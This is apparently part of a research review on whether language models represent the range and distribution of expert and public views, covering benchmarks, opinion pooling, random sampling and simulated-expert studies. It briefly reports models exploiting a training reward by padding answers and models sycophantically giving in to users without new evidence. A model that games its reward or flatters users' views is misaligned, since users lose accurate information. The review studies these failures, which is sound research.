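OvertonBench is one of the four. Another is PLURALEVAL, which Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) present in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. They took about 1,200 Reddit threads, split the comments into separate claims, merged the duplicates and had a program check which claims each model's answer implied. This measures content more directly than asking people whether they feel represented. However, Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and a reviewer objected that the method mostly ignores how many people hold each opinion. Another concern was whether higher scores match what people would call pluralistic.

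### Training a model to cover more

The easiest way to get more perspectives from a model is to ask for them. Sorensen and colleagues also suggested sampling several answers from a model to approximate the Overton window. They thought that ordinary training on users' preferences might push models towards Overton pluralism, but only as far as users like such answers.

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) presents an early system designed for pluralism. Several smaller models, each trained on text from a different community, comment on a question, and a larger model merges their comments into one answer. This makes each perspective easy to trace to its source. But every answer requires running several models, and as Wu and Bodhwani point out, reweighting the components cannot recover a perspective that none of them has. For example, a cosmology version with no component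 trained on modified gravity would depend on the merging model to detect that this perspective was missing.

Fu and colleagues instead trained a single model to produce the range by itself. Their data came from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations with perspectives that an AI model wrote and people later reviewed. They removed near-duplicates and made sure that each situation had at least five distinct reference perspectives. During training, the model writes a group of answers to the same situation, a program scores each one, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that beat the group's average. The score has three parts:

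- Coverage is worth up to 1.5 and depends on the share of reference perspectives that the answer matches. The program pairs each position in the answer with at most one reference, so a vague sentence cannot count as several perspectives.
- Uniqueness is worth up to 0.3 and depends on the share of the answer's positions that differ from each other.
- Format is worth up to 0.2, for laying out the positions and the summary in a fixed way.

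Fu and colleagues tested the result in three ways. First, a program estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly answers to held-out situations from the same data implied the reference perspectives. Second, GPT-5.4 rated answers to some of these situations for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factuality. Qwen3-8B, a small model they had trained, got the highest average rating. Third, they ran the machine-judged version of OvertonBench, whose questions come from outside this data.

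| System | Match with reference perspectives | Machine-judged OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told to give several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training, without that instruction | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly improved the small Qwen model on all three tests. But the trained model beat the much larger GPT-5.4 only on situations like those it trained on, and GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on OvertonBench. Part of Qwen's lead on the familiar situations may therefore come from learning how ValuePrism divides and words its perspectives.

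The uniqueness part was necessary. When Fu and colleagues removed it, coverage hardly changed, but the answers grew longer and more repetitive during training because writing more was an easy way to match more references. Giving uniqueness the same weight as coverage was worse. For a smaller Qwen model, the match score on situations with five reference perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

None of the three parts measures validity. An unsupported position does not lower the reward as long as it is distinct from the others, so an answer could in principle list every reference perspective, add five invented ones and still receive the full reward. This may be tolerable for everyday moral situations, where almost any perspective has some adherents, but a model trained this way on physics would not learn to leave out crank theories. Adding a reward for validity would help, but the reference list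 would then have to be nearly complete, or the model would learn to omit legitimate positions missing from it.

### What research questions would require

Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose questions that need no specialist knowledge, but a few have a large empirical part, such as "Does social media cause harm to young people?" Psychologists disagree about that question on the basis of surveys and experiments, while its Overton window in OvertonBench consists of the views of about 60 members of the public.

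That procedure doesn't test for evidence, which is half the definition of a reasonable answer. It includes a hypothesis with good evidence but few adherents only if one of those adherents is in the sample. If 1% of a population holds a view, a random sample of 60 people has about a 45% chance of including anyone who holds it. For a research question, someone has to add any positions from the literature that nobody in the sample holds.

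The rating question would also need to change, because feeling represented is different from being correctly described. A supporter of string theory might give a low rating to an answer that accurately says no experiment has confirmed the theory, and a high rating to one that exaggerates its successes. Training on such ratings could teach a model to flatter every camp. It would be better to have supporters of a position judge whether the answer states the position and its main argument as they would, and have specialists who don't hold the position check what the answer reports about the evidence.

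Small groups of raters also make the averages unreliable. In OvertonBench, the largest group on each question had on average about half of the 60 participants, and the rest were spread over six or seven other groups of about four people each. Suppose ratings within a group have a standard deviation of about one point and the group's true average is 3.5, so the answer should fail. It would wrongly pass about once in 300 tries with 30 raters, but about once in six with four. Many research topics have only a few dozen active specialists, so recruiting more raters is often not possible. Wu and Bodhwani advise reporting the size of every group and checking finer divisions against coarser ones.

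Clustering also suits researchers poorly because it puts each person in exactly one group. A cosmologist who gives constant dark energy a credence of 0.5 and varying dark energy 0.4 doesn't fit neatly into either camp. Researchers may also vote for a hypothesis they believe is false but worth pursuing, unless separate statements cover whether it is true and whether it is worth pursuing.

For a small field, skipping the clustering is probably more practical. A few specialists could write out the positions, each with its main argument and evidence, and others could add what is missing and remove what doesn't belong. A program could then compare a model's answer with this list claim by claim, as PLURALEVAL does with Reddit comments, and report coverage and validity. The reliability of the scores would depend on the quality of the list, and therefore on the choice of specialists.

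### Coverage that disappears during a conversation

All these scores come from a model's answer to a single question. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object that people use models in conversation, where models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. A model might defend constant dark energy to one user and varying dark energy to another, because each had hinted at their own view. Its answers would look diverse taken together, but neither user would see a view they didn't already hold. An Overton-pluralistic answer is less exposed to this problem at first, because it contains all the positions, but the model can still abandon them when the user objects.

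To test this, Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the user asks for guidance and makes a contestable claim, and in the second, they insist or complain without giving new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2% of cases. GPT-4o, an older model tested on 100 of the conversations, did so in 81.4%. Only 18.4% of Claude's changes of position and 11.2% of GPT-4o's rested on a new argument or consideration.

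They also scored each reply to the pressure with what they call the Pluralistic Repair Score, the average of

*S · G · R*

*S* is 1 if the reply marks the limits of the view it expresses, and *G* is 1 if it names the competing view or evidence. *R* is 1 if the model gives reasons for keeping its position or changes it for good reasons, 0.5 for mixed cases, and 0 if it gives in without good reason. The terms are multiplied, so a reply that scores 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. Claude averaged 0.21 and GPT-4o 0.14.

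The study is small, and Vishwarupe and colleagues present it as an illustration. The paper calls its rates of giving in a lower bound, but annotators had to count ambiguous changes as giving in, which would tend to raise those rates. The conversations mostly covered personal and civic matters. Both models did best on disputed empirical claims, where they sometimes kept their position because of the evidence, so the problem may be milder for research questions.

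Mundada and colleagues found that coverage falls as soon as the prompt reveals what the user believes, so pressure may not be necessary. Training might reduce the effect. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes PlurPO, a model trained on a plurality of preferences. One test used pairs of stories that told the same personal conflict from opposite sides, so a model that always agrees would tell both narrators they were right. PlurPO did this less often than the comparison models, and did not compensate by blaming both narrators. It is unknown whether this result carries over to a physicist arguing for a favourite theory.

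A benchmark for research questions could directly check whether the user's opinion affects coverage by asking each question in several versions. One would be neutral, one would come from a user who says they are sure dark energy is constant, and one from a user who says they are sure it varies. Coverage should be about the same in every version, and it should stay that way if the user merely insists in a follow-up. If the user instead brings up a new analysis of supernovae, the model should change how much support it reports for each position, but drop a position only if the analysis rules it out.

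## What would it mean to match the distribution of researchers' views?

A model is distributionally pluralistic for a group of researchers if it gives each answer with the same probability as the group does. No model will meet that condition exactly, so a developer needs a way to measure how far off it is. The simplest is total variation distance:

*TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|*

*P(y)* is the share of researchers who give answer *y*, and *Q(y)* is the model's probability of giving it. Suppose experts split 70/20/10 among three theories, while the model gives the same theories 95%, 5% and 0% of the time. The differences are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and half their sum is the total variation distance, 0.25. This means a quarter of the model's answers would have to change to match the experts. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 means the two have no answers in common. Jensen-Shannon divergence,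 another common measure, compares each distribution with the midpoint between them and averages the two results.

The distance can be small even when the model makes an important omission. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, the experts again split 70/20/10 and the model splits 70/30/0. The distance is only 0.10, but the model never mentions a view that one expert in ten holds. A model that split 60/30/10 would have the same distance and omit nothing, so it makes sense to report missing answers separately.

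The distribution that the model should match is also uncertain. The two physics polls on dark energy are about 0.18 apart, so a model that matched one perfectly would be that far from the other. Even a random sample of 77 people would typically differ from the population by about 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a sample of 1,675. A distance of 0.08 from the conference poll would therefore not be evidence that the model was wrong.

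### Drawing one answer or reporting them all

Taken literally, the definition describes a model that draws each user's answer at random from the distribution of researchers' views. A model could instead tell every user that experts split 70/20/10 among three answers. This doesn't meet the literal definition, because everyone gets the same response, but it shows each user the whole distribution instead of one draw from it.

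Reporting the distribution suits a research assistant much better than sampling an answer from it. With sampling, a user who is given the third theory isn't told that nine in ten experts disagree, and a colleague who asks the same question may get a different answer.

Drawing at random helps the field as a whole by keeping some researchers looking at minority theories. But it divides researchers among theories by popularity, which is generally not the best division of effort. A researcher who sees the whole distribution can knowingly choose a neglected theory.

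Random draws make more sense in simulations. If a sociologist is testing a questionnaire on a hundred simulated physicists, each one should give a single answer, and the answers should vary as real physicists' answers would. Sorensen and colleagues had such uses in mind for distributional pluralism, and they accept that randomness is undesirable when someone needs tight control over a model's behaviour.

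### Can a model draw at random?

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether models can make such draws. They told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, how often to give each answer, then asked it for a single answer in each of 200 separate calls. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, it answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times. The model used the percentages only to pick the likelier answer.

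Developers can't fix this by raising the model's "temperature", a setting that evens out the probabilities of its possible next words. GPT-4o's probabilities were so lopsided that a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, and the maximum is 2. GPT-4o was no better at picking random numbers. When asked for one between 1 and 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

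Jang and colleagues then tried ten kinds of prompt on five target distributions. With eight of them, they asked the model for one draw per call, in some cases after warning it about its bias or showing it 20 suitable examples. The average distance between the model's answers and the targets ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across these eight. With the other two, they asked the model to describe the distribution, either as a list of 20 draws or as percentages, and the distance averaged 0.03 for both. This low distance is less impressive because the prompt had already stated the distribution.

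A harder test used 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, where the model had to know or guess how people had answered. In one version, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 simulated people, with the prompt specifying each person's race, sex, age, education, income and party. The average distance between the combined answers and the real ones was 0.46. Drawing the simulated people from the actual respondents to each question did not help. When GPT-4o instead estimated the percentages in one call, the distance was 0.22, which is still larger than the gap between the two physics polls. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also reports that distributions a model states directly tend to be more accurate than ones built from its repeated answers, except in models trained specifically on behavioural data.

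The training that teaches models to follow instructions seems to be a major cause. When Jang and colleagues compared three small models before and after this training, the average distance from the target rose from about 0.2 to between 0.34 and 0.54. They also tested five other models on the five targets. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.29, clearly better than GPT-4o's 0.52, but the five models missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 drawing tests. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed every test when they had to make each draw separately. It is unclear how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

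However, a developer can supply the randomness from outside the model. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, and all but the smallest models could reliably convert it into a draw. For a 70/20/10 split, a number below 0.7 would mean the first theory, one from 0.7 to 0.9 the second, and anything higher the third. Letting the model run code also worked, but only if the code started from a different seed each time, because otherwise it could return the same number on every call.

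Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, found a method that needs no outside help. The model writes a long string of random characters, then does arithmetic on it to choose an answer, for example by adding up the character codes and using the last digit of the total. Each character may be somewhat biased, but the biases largely cancel out in the sum. When two answers had unequal target probabilities, this method cut GPT-4o's Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target from 0.117 to about 0.010. On a 70/30 target, a model that always gives the likelier answer scores 0.117. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o make up a single random number for its 70/30 choice, every number fell between 0.23 and 0.65, below the 0.7 cutoff, so the answer never changed.

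Training can also help. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained models on many sets of varied answers to the same task, such as different people's survey responses. In 14 of 15 comparisons on new multiple-choice data, these models assigned better probabilities to the recorded answers than the untuned base models did.

The easiest way to make random draws is probably to have the model state the distribution and ordinary software sample from it. In Jang and colleagues' tests, this method came within 0.05 of every target. But the system would then already have a description of the whole distribution, which a researcher would usually rather see than a random draw.

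A model that describes the distribution of views well may not follow it when a user just asks for an answer. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models to predict how people in particular countries answered the World Values Survey. For 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the one the model was most likely to give. Similarly, a model might report that most cosmologists favour one theory but use another when helping to plan an experiment, so developers should test both its descriptions and its behaviour. The stated distributions in the study were also slightly flatter than the real ones. A model with the same tendency on research questions would make a field look more divided than it is.

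### A share of experts is not a probability

Suppose 100 experts assess hypothesis A. Seventy give it a credence of 0.55, and the other thirty give it 0.05. A poll that asks whether A is more likely true than false will find 70% in favour. But the average credence is

*0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.40*

so on average these experts think A is probably false. The poll records which side each person is on and loses the fact that the majority is barely convinced while the minority is almost certain. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, give a smaller example in which three epidemiologists are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be eradicated by 2030. Two of the three favour the claim, yet their average credence is 50%.

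If the poll asked for credences, a model could describe the two camps, which is more informative than either 70% or 0.40.

### Combining credences

The average of 0.40 is an example of a linear opinion pool. In general, each expert *i* has a credence *Pᵢ(A)* and a weight *wᵢ*, with weights that add up to 1, and the pooled probability is

*P(A) = Σ wᵢ · Pᵢ(A)*

A logarithmic pool, also known as a geometric pool, multiplies the credences instead, with the weights as exponents:

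*P(A) ∝ Π Pᵢ(A)^wᵢ*

The same calculation for "not A" gives a second number, and dividing both by their total makes them add up to 1. In a third method, multiplicative pooling, the credences are multiplied without those fractional exponents, so every additional expert counts as additional evidence. The methods give very different results for the same 100 experts:

| Summary of the 100 experts | Result for A |
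|---|---|
| Share who favour A | 0.70 |
| Median credence | 0.55 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.40 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.32 |
| Multiplicative pool | less than 10⁻³² |

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the right method depends on what the pooled number is for. A linear pool can be justified as a fair representation of the group. When there are more than two possibilities, it is the only kind of pool that keeps any opinion everyone shares and bases its probability for each claim only on the experts' probabilities for that claim. But Dietrich and List don't think it can be justified as the best way to track the truth.

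One problem with a linear pool is that its result depends on whether we update on new evidence before or after averaging. Suppose a new experiment gives a result that is twice as likely if A is true as if A is false. If we update the linear pool of 0.40, it rises to 0.57. If each expert updates first and we then take the average, we get 0.53. The logarithmic pool gives 0.49 in either order, but a single expert with a credence of exactly zero makes it zero, however confident everyone else is.

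Distributional pluralism is about fair representation, so a linear pool suits it better. A user who wants to know whether A is true may instead want to give more weight to better judges.

### Weighting experts by past accuracy

The best-known way to do this is Roger Cooke's "classical model". Experts answer the questions of interest, along with calibration questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will learn later. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, the true value should fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles about nine times in ten. The method scores experts on their statistical accuracy and on how informative their estimates are, and gives more weight to those who score higher.

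The classical model was used in 33 professional studies between 2006 and March 2015. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in them were statistically accurate. That alone is a reason to be wary of giving every expert's view equal weight. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the performance-weighted combination did better than equal weights in all but one of the studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that pooling the experts' full distributions improved predictions by 29% with equal weights and by 58% with performance weights, relative to a simple average of the experts' medians.

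The comparison across the 33 studies somewhat favors the method, because it used the same calibration questions to set the weights and to judge the result. True tests on new questions are rarely possible, because the quantities people consult experts about often stay unknown for years. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, a study of whether invasive carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie, found that the weighted combination did somewhat worse on questions not used to set the weights, but still better than equal weights. Cooke co-authored much of this evidence, and critics have disputed how large the advantage is.

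The method is harder to apply to a dispute between theories. Cosmologists could predict the results of the next supernova catalogue, and we could score their predictions when it came out. But someone who is good at predicting measurements may not be good at judging whether dark energy varies, and nobody has a track record on questions of that kind. For now, past accuracy seems more useful for checking whether a confident minority deserves attention than for producing one precise probability.

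### Experts who share data and teachers

The number in the last row of the table is tiny because the calculation treats each expert as having separate evidence. Thirty people who are almost certain that A is false then count as thirty strong, independent findings against it. If they had all read the same paper, there would be only one finding. Dietrich and List therefore recommend logarithmic pooling when experts share their information and multiplicative pooling when their information is private.

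Researchers in the same field are closer to the first case. Most cosmologists who study dark energy rely on the same few surveys, and many learned to analyse them from the same people. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) point out in *Independent Opinions?* that people's opinions can be statistically dependent even if they form them in isolation.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of *n* equally good experts have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as that of

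*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent experts. With a correlation of just 0.1, a hundred experts are worth about nine. With 0.5, they are worth about two, and recruiting a thousand more would hardly change that. The correlation is difficult to measure on an open question because nobody knows yet who is in error. But a model can at least say when most of the supporters of a theory rely on the same dataset, which a percentage alone does not reveal.

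### Does a proportional answer preserve a field's fashions?

The distribution of researchers' views reflects funding, prestige and habit as well as evidence. A model that matched physicists' views in early 1997 would hardly ever have mentioned "missing energy", and one that matched geologists' views in the 1930s would have given continental drift little space. Proportional answers may therefore pass on whatever is fashionable and make it harder for researchers to change their minds.

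Reporting the distribution could even be worse than random draws in this respect. *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs* (Oktar and Lombrozo, 2025) reviews research on how people draw conclusions from summaries of strangers' judgements, such as ratings and polls. Suppose 70% of a field favours A, and each year a random tenth of its researchers give up their own view and defer to the model. If the model draws each answer at random from the distribution, support stays at about 70%. If it reports the distribution and the deferring researchers all side with the majority, support reaches about 90% after ten years without any new evidence. Real researchers are presumably less passive, but the example shows why a model should give the arguments alongside the percentages.

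The best reply to the objection is that readers can check a reported distribution. A reader who learns from a model that 24% of the respondents to a physics poll chose a cosmological constant can find the poll, see who answered it, and decide how much to trust the figure. A random draw gives the reader nothing comparable to check. A reader can also accept the figure without accepting the majority's view. A geologist in the 1930s who learned that most colleagues rejected continental drift would have learned something true about geologists, and could still have asked whether their reasons were good.

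This reply works only if the percentages come from a real survey. A model can produce plausible percentages without one, but Jang and colleagues caution that nobody can verify them in advance for a population that hasn't been surveyed. A model that cites a survey should therefore give its name, date, respondents and question. For the many research questions that no survey has covered, the model should say so and describe the positions without inventing percentages.

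## Do current language models reproduce expert disagreement?

In studies so far, language models mostly do not reproduce expert disagreement. When a model simulates a panel of experts, its answers are usually fairly close to the panel's average or most common answer, but they vary much less than the experts' answers. Part of the missing variety probably comes from how researchers ran the models.

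### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

The Clark Center's expert panels, formerly the IGM Economic Experts Panel, ask prominent academic economists whether they agree with propositions about economic policy. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared the answers of 179 of these economists with those of 15 models from five companies. The economists had given 45,983 responses to 885 propositions. Each model answered every proposition once, in the role of an expert academic economist, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10.

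| Response | All economists | Economists with an opinion | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | | |

The models almost never chose "strongly agree", but they chose "uncertain" only about half as often as economists who had an opinion. Their average stated confidence was 7.47, compared with 5.78 for the economists. The share of "uncertain" answers differed a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it for 32.9% of the propositions and Grok 4.1 for 0.7%.

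The models' written reasons may be more forceful than their votes. Gürdal and Torul compared each reason with five sample reasons, one for each possible vote, and estimated an average probability of 22.3% for "strongly agree". They suspect that training models to sound neutral makes them less likely to vote "strongly agree". However, Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models studied, wrote the sample reasons. Votes inferred from the reasons also matched the economists' most common answer much less often than the models' actual votes did, so this measure may be noisy.

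### What a match with the majority measures

The models' actual votes matched the economists' most common answer on 45% to 65% of the propositions. Gürdal and Torul call this rate "accuracy", but note that it doesn't distinguish being right from agreeing with the largest group.

Matching the panel's most common answer is also a poor measure of whether a model reproduces the distribution of answers. Suppose 40% of economists agree with a proposition, 35% disagree and 25% are uncertain. A model that always agrees gets a perfect score, although 60% of the panel answered differently. A model that draws its answers at random from the panel's exact distribution is distributionally pluralistic, but it matches the most common answer only 40% of the time.

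The economists gave their panel's most common answer 52.4% of the time, counting only responses with a confidence rating. A model that perfectly imitated the panel would therefore give that answer about 52% of the time, but 13 of the 15 models gave it more often.

The models' answers were further from the most common answer when economists' votes were more spread out or more economists were uncertain. This accounted for most of the models' apparent decline on recent propositions. Some of the effect is unavoidable, because when the vote is as close as 40 to 35, individual economists often differ from the most common answer too.

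Comparing pairs of respondents gives clearer evidence that the models disagree with each other less than economists do. Two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for two economists. On the one-third of propositions that divided economists most, the figures were 61.0% and 31.2%. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company, so a researcher who consults models from several companies gets a much narrower range of answers than a panel of economists would give.

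All 15 models were also less likely to agree with economists who reported very high confidence, and these economists often held minority positions. On average, the chance of agreement fell by 1.85 percentage points for each extra point of confidence an economist reported.

The models' own confidence was also not a reliable sign of disagreement among the economists. For each one-point increase in the standard deviation of the economists' votes on the five-point scale, confidence fell by about 2.5 points out of ten for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but by only 0.7 for Grok 4.1.

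### 277 simulated philosophers

Gürdal and Torul gave every model the same role, so their study doesn't test whether one model can play many different experts. Shi and Haupt (2026) tested this in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* by having models answer as each of 277 real philosophers, based on a profile of the person's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests. The models answered 100 questions from the PhilPapers Survey, a large poll of professional philosophers. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three small open models, one of them both before and after extra training.

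With answers coded from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", the variance on each question averaged 0.062 for the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the seven models, so the human variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times as large. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers varied the most of any model's, yet on ten questions its simulated philosophers all gave the same answer. GPT-5.1's varied the least, even less than those of the small Llama 3.1 8B, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily do better.

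Shi and Haupt found that the loss of variety was associated with exaggerated differences between specialists and other philosophers. In the full PhilPapers Survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to accept an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the models' answers, the gap averaged 69 points.

GPT-5.1 also linked the philosophy of biology very strongly (a correlation of 0.93) with the "biological" view of personal identity, which the full survey did not find. The models may be linking the two because the words are similar. The full survey is a better check on these effects than the sample of 277, which had fewer than five of the relevant specialists. Some strong links are real, such as the one between philosophy of religion and theism. In the full survey, 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorse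 theism, and GPT-5.1 reproduced that pattern.

The models also exaggerated the correlations between philosophers' views on different questions. Shi and Haupt found that the six patterns of answers that best summarise how philosophers differ explained 22.4% of the variation among real philosophers and 28% to 34% among simulated ones.

This result is less certain than the one about variance because 80.9% of the human answers were missing. The average philosopher answered about 19 of the 100 questions. If they skipped questions at random, only about ten people answered any given pair of questions, and a correlation based on ten people is mostly noise. Fewer of the models' answers were missing, between 30% and 64%, so the two sets of correlations are not equally reliable.

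Missing answers could also affect the variance. Philosophers may skip questions they have no firm view on. If so, those who answered would be more divided than the profession as a whole.

### What fine-tuning changed

Shi and Haupt then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,434 pairs, each containing a philosopher's real answer and its opposite, to favor the real answer. Overall, this brought the correlations between the model's answers to different questions closer to those in philosophers' answers, reducing one measure of the mismatch by 60%.

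But the variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions the model now gave the same answer for every philosopher. Shi and Haupt suggest that the model may have had too few examples or fitted them too closely. The method may also contribute, since it rewards the model for picking the right side for each person and not for matching the spread of answers.

### Why a model can know the spread and not show it

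Both studies used temperature 0, where a model always gives its most probable answer. This makes the results reproducible, but it also hides any disagreement that the model's less probable answers may reflect.

Suppose a group of philosophers is half metaphysicians and half ethicists, and a model predicts exactly how each half divides on two questions. We code "accept" as 1 and "reject" as 0.

| | Metaphysicians who accept | Ethicists who accept | Variance | Correlation between specialism and view |
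|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, real philosophers | 70% | 60% | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Question 1, model at temperature 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | none |
| Question 2, real philosophers | 60% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Question 2, model at temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 1.00 |

On the first question, most people in both halves accept the view, so the model predicts that everyone accepts it. On the second, the halves lean slightly in opposite directions, and the model predicts that everyone in each half answers the way that half leans. Averaged over the two questions, the real variance is 1.9 times the model's. A model with perfect knowledge could therefore show both of Shi and Haupt's main results: too little variance and specialists who all think alike.

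A standard formula gives the general reason. If *Y* is a person's answer and *X* is their profile, then

*Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])*

The first term is the average disagreement among people who share a profile, and the second is the variance between the averages of different profiles. At temperature 0, the model predicts the same answer for everyone with the same profile, so its first term is zero. Two philosophers with the same specialism and similar careers can easily disagree about free will, so the first term is probably large for real philosophers.

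Temperature is probably not the whole explanation. In their study of the World Values Survey, Liu and colleagues also measured entropy, which is higher when opinion is more evenly spread. Entropy averaged 0.77 for the public's answers and 0.83 to 0.87 for the percentages that three models stated when asked, but only 0.17 to 0.51 for the probabilities behind the models' own answers. Drawing answers at random from those probabilities would restore some of the disagreement but still leave too little. The survey covered the general public, but the same gap could exist for experts.

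### Similar averages, less disagreement

In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) report a more favourable result. They simulated 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science. The people and their simulated counterparts rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist" and "Our best physical theories are true or approximately true," on a scale from 0 to 100. Most concerned scientific realism, roughly the view that science describes the world as it really is.

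Pizzochero and Dellaferrera used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, because it came out before the survey results and could not have memorised them. They gave the model only each physicist's field, type of work and years of experience. For the philosophers, they also included the position each person held in the debate, which makes a good match between the model's answers and the philosophers' answers less surprising.

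On a typical statement, the average simulated rating differed from the average human rating by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano gave almost the same figure for physicists. But the standard deviation of the human ratings was on average 14.7 points larger than that of the simulated ratings for physicists, and 12.2 points larger for philosophers. The study's results therefore also show the loss of variety that Shi and Haupt describe, although the study emphasises the similar averages.

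The two findings are compatible. If five physicists rate a statement 20 and five rate it 80, their average is 50. Ten simulated physicists who all rate it close to 50 can have the same average, but they express a lukewarm view that none of the real physicists holds. Similarly, people's ratings in the study usually spread across the whole scale or piled up towards one end, while the simulated ratings formed a bell curve.

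Pizzochero and Dellaferrera treat the overlap between the two sets of ratings as further evidence of resemblance, but people's ratings are so spread out that almost any set of moderate ratings would overlap with them.

They also report that the simulated respondents were more coherent than the human ones, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.0 for philosophers on a scale from 0 to 50. They measured coherence by reversing the ratings of statements that oppose realism and then calculating how little each respondent's ratings varied. A respondent who rated every statement 50, the midpoint, would get the top score, so part of the extra coherence may be because the models tended to avoid extreme ratings.

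### Forecasters, security staff and finance chiefs

The result is similar for forecasts. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o play 2,368 economic specialists in 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Its median forecasts were about as accurate as the human panel's, including for 2024 and 2025, which came after its training data ended.

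But the simulated forecasters hardly disagreed. In a typical round, their forecasts of the next year's inflation had a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for the human forecasts, and at least the middle half of the simulated forecasts were identical. Leaving out the personal descriptions made no measurable difference to accuracy. Each simulated forecaster saw the same central bank statement and economic data, whereas real forecasters presumably use their own data and methods.

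*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed six people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks on an organisation's computers. Six models then played each of these people ten times. The models ran at their default settings rather than at temperature 0, so their answers kept some randomness.

The people often disagreed, while the models tended to give moderate answers that resembled general advice on best practice. This suggests that ordinary randomness does not restore expert disagreement. But Giarimpampa and colleagues' main comparison used only the most common or middle answer from the ten runs, which removes much of that randomness. Six people are also too few to show how opinion divides within a profession.

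Models predict people's answers much better when given more information about each person. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) used GPT-5.4, a newer model than those in the other studies, to predict 6,075 survey answers in which chief financial officers of public companies rated their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100.

Within a quarter, the standard deviation of the predictions was on average 75% of that of the human answers. It was only 26% for first-time respondents, whose profiles contained little beyond their job and company, and 90% when the profile also included the officer's own earlier answers. We would expect this from the variance formula, because people who share a more detailed profile disagree less.

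For research questions, this remedy is only partly useful. Much of the restored variety comes from the officers' earlier answers, and a developer would have to survey cosmologists to get the equivalent answers from them. Once that survey exists, a model can report its results directly. The method could still help update an old survey if past answers predict how each expert would respond to new evidence. However, Graham and colleagues studied finance executives, not researchers.

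### From simulated experts to ordinary answers

Studies in which AI models simulate particular experts don't show whether an ordinary answer would leave out positions. A cosmologist who asks a model about dark energy doesn't usually want it to answer as a particular colleague. The model might pick constant dark energy every time it has to choose one position, yet list all the serious alternatives when asked an open question.

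The philosopher David Freeborn's work is a little closer to ordinary use. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that he gave various models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey and found that they often agree with each other where philosophers don't. The models also differed from philosophers on some topics, for example by favouring vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat.

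Freeborn argues that the answers are some evidence of the positions models express in typical conversations, though these positions may change under pressure from the user. The university's account gives no figures, but the finding is consistent with Gürdal and Torul's comparison of pairs. However, survey questions prompt the model to choose a position, unlike open questions.

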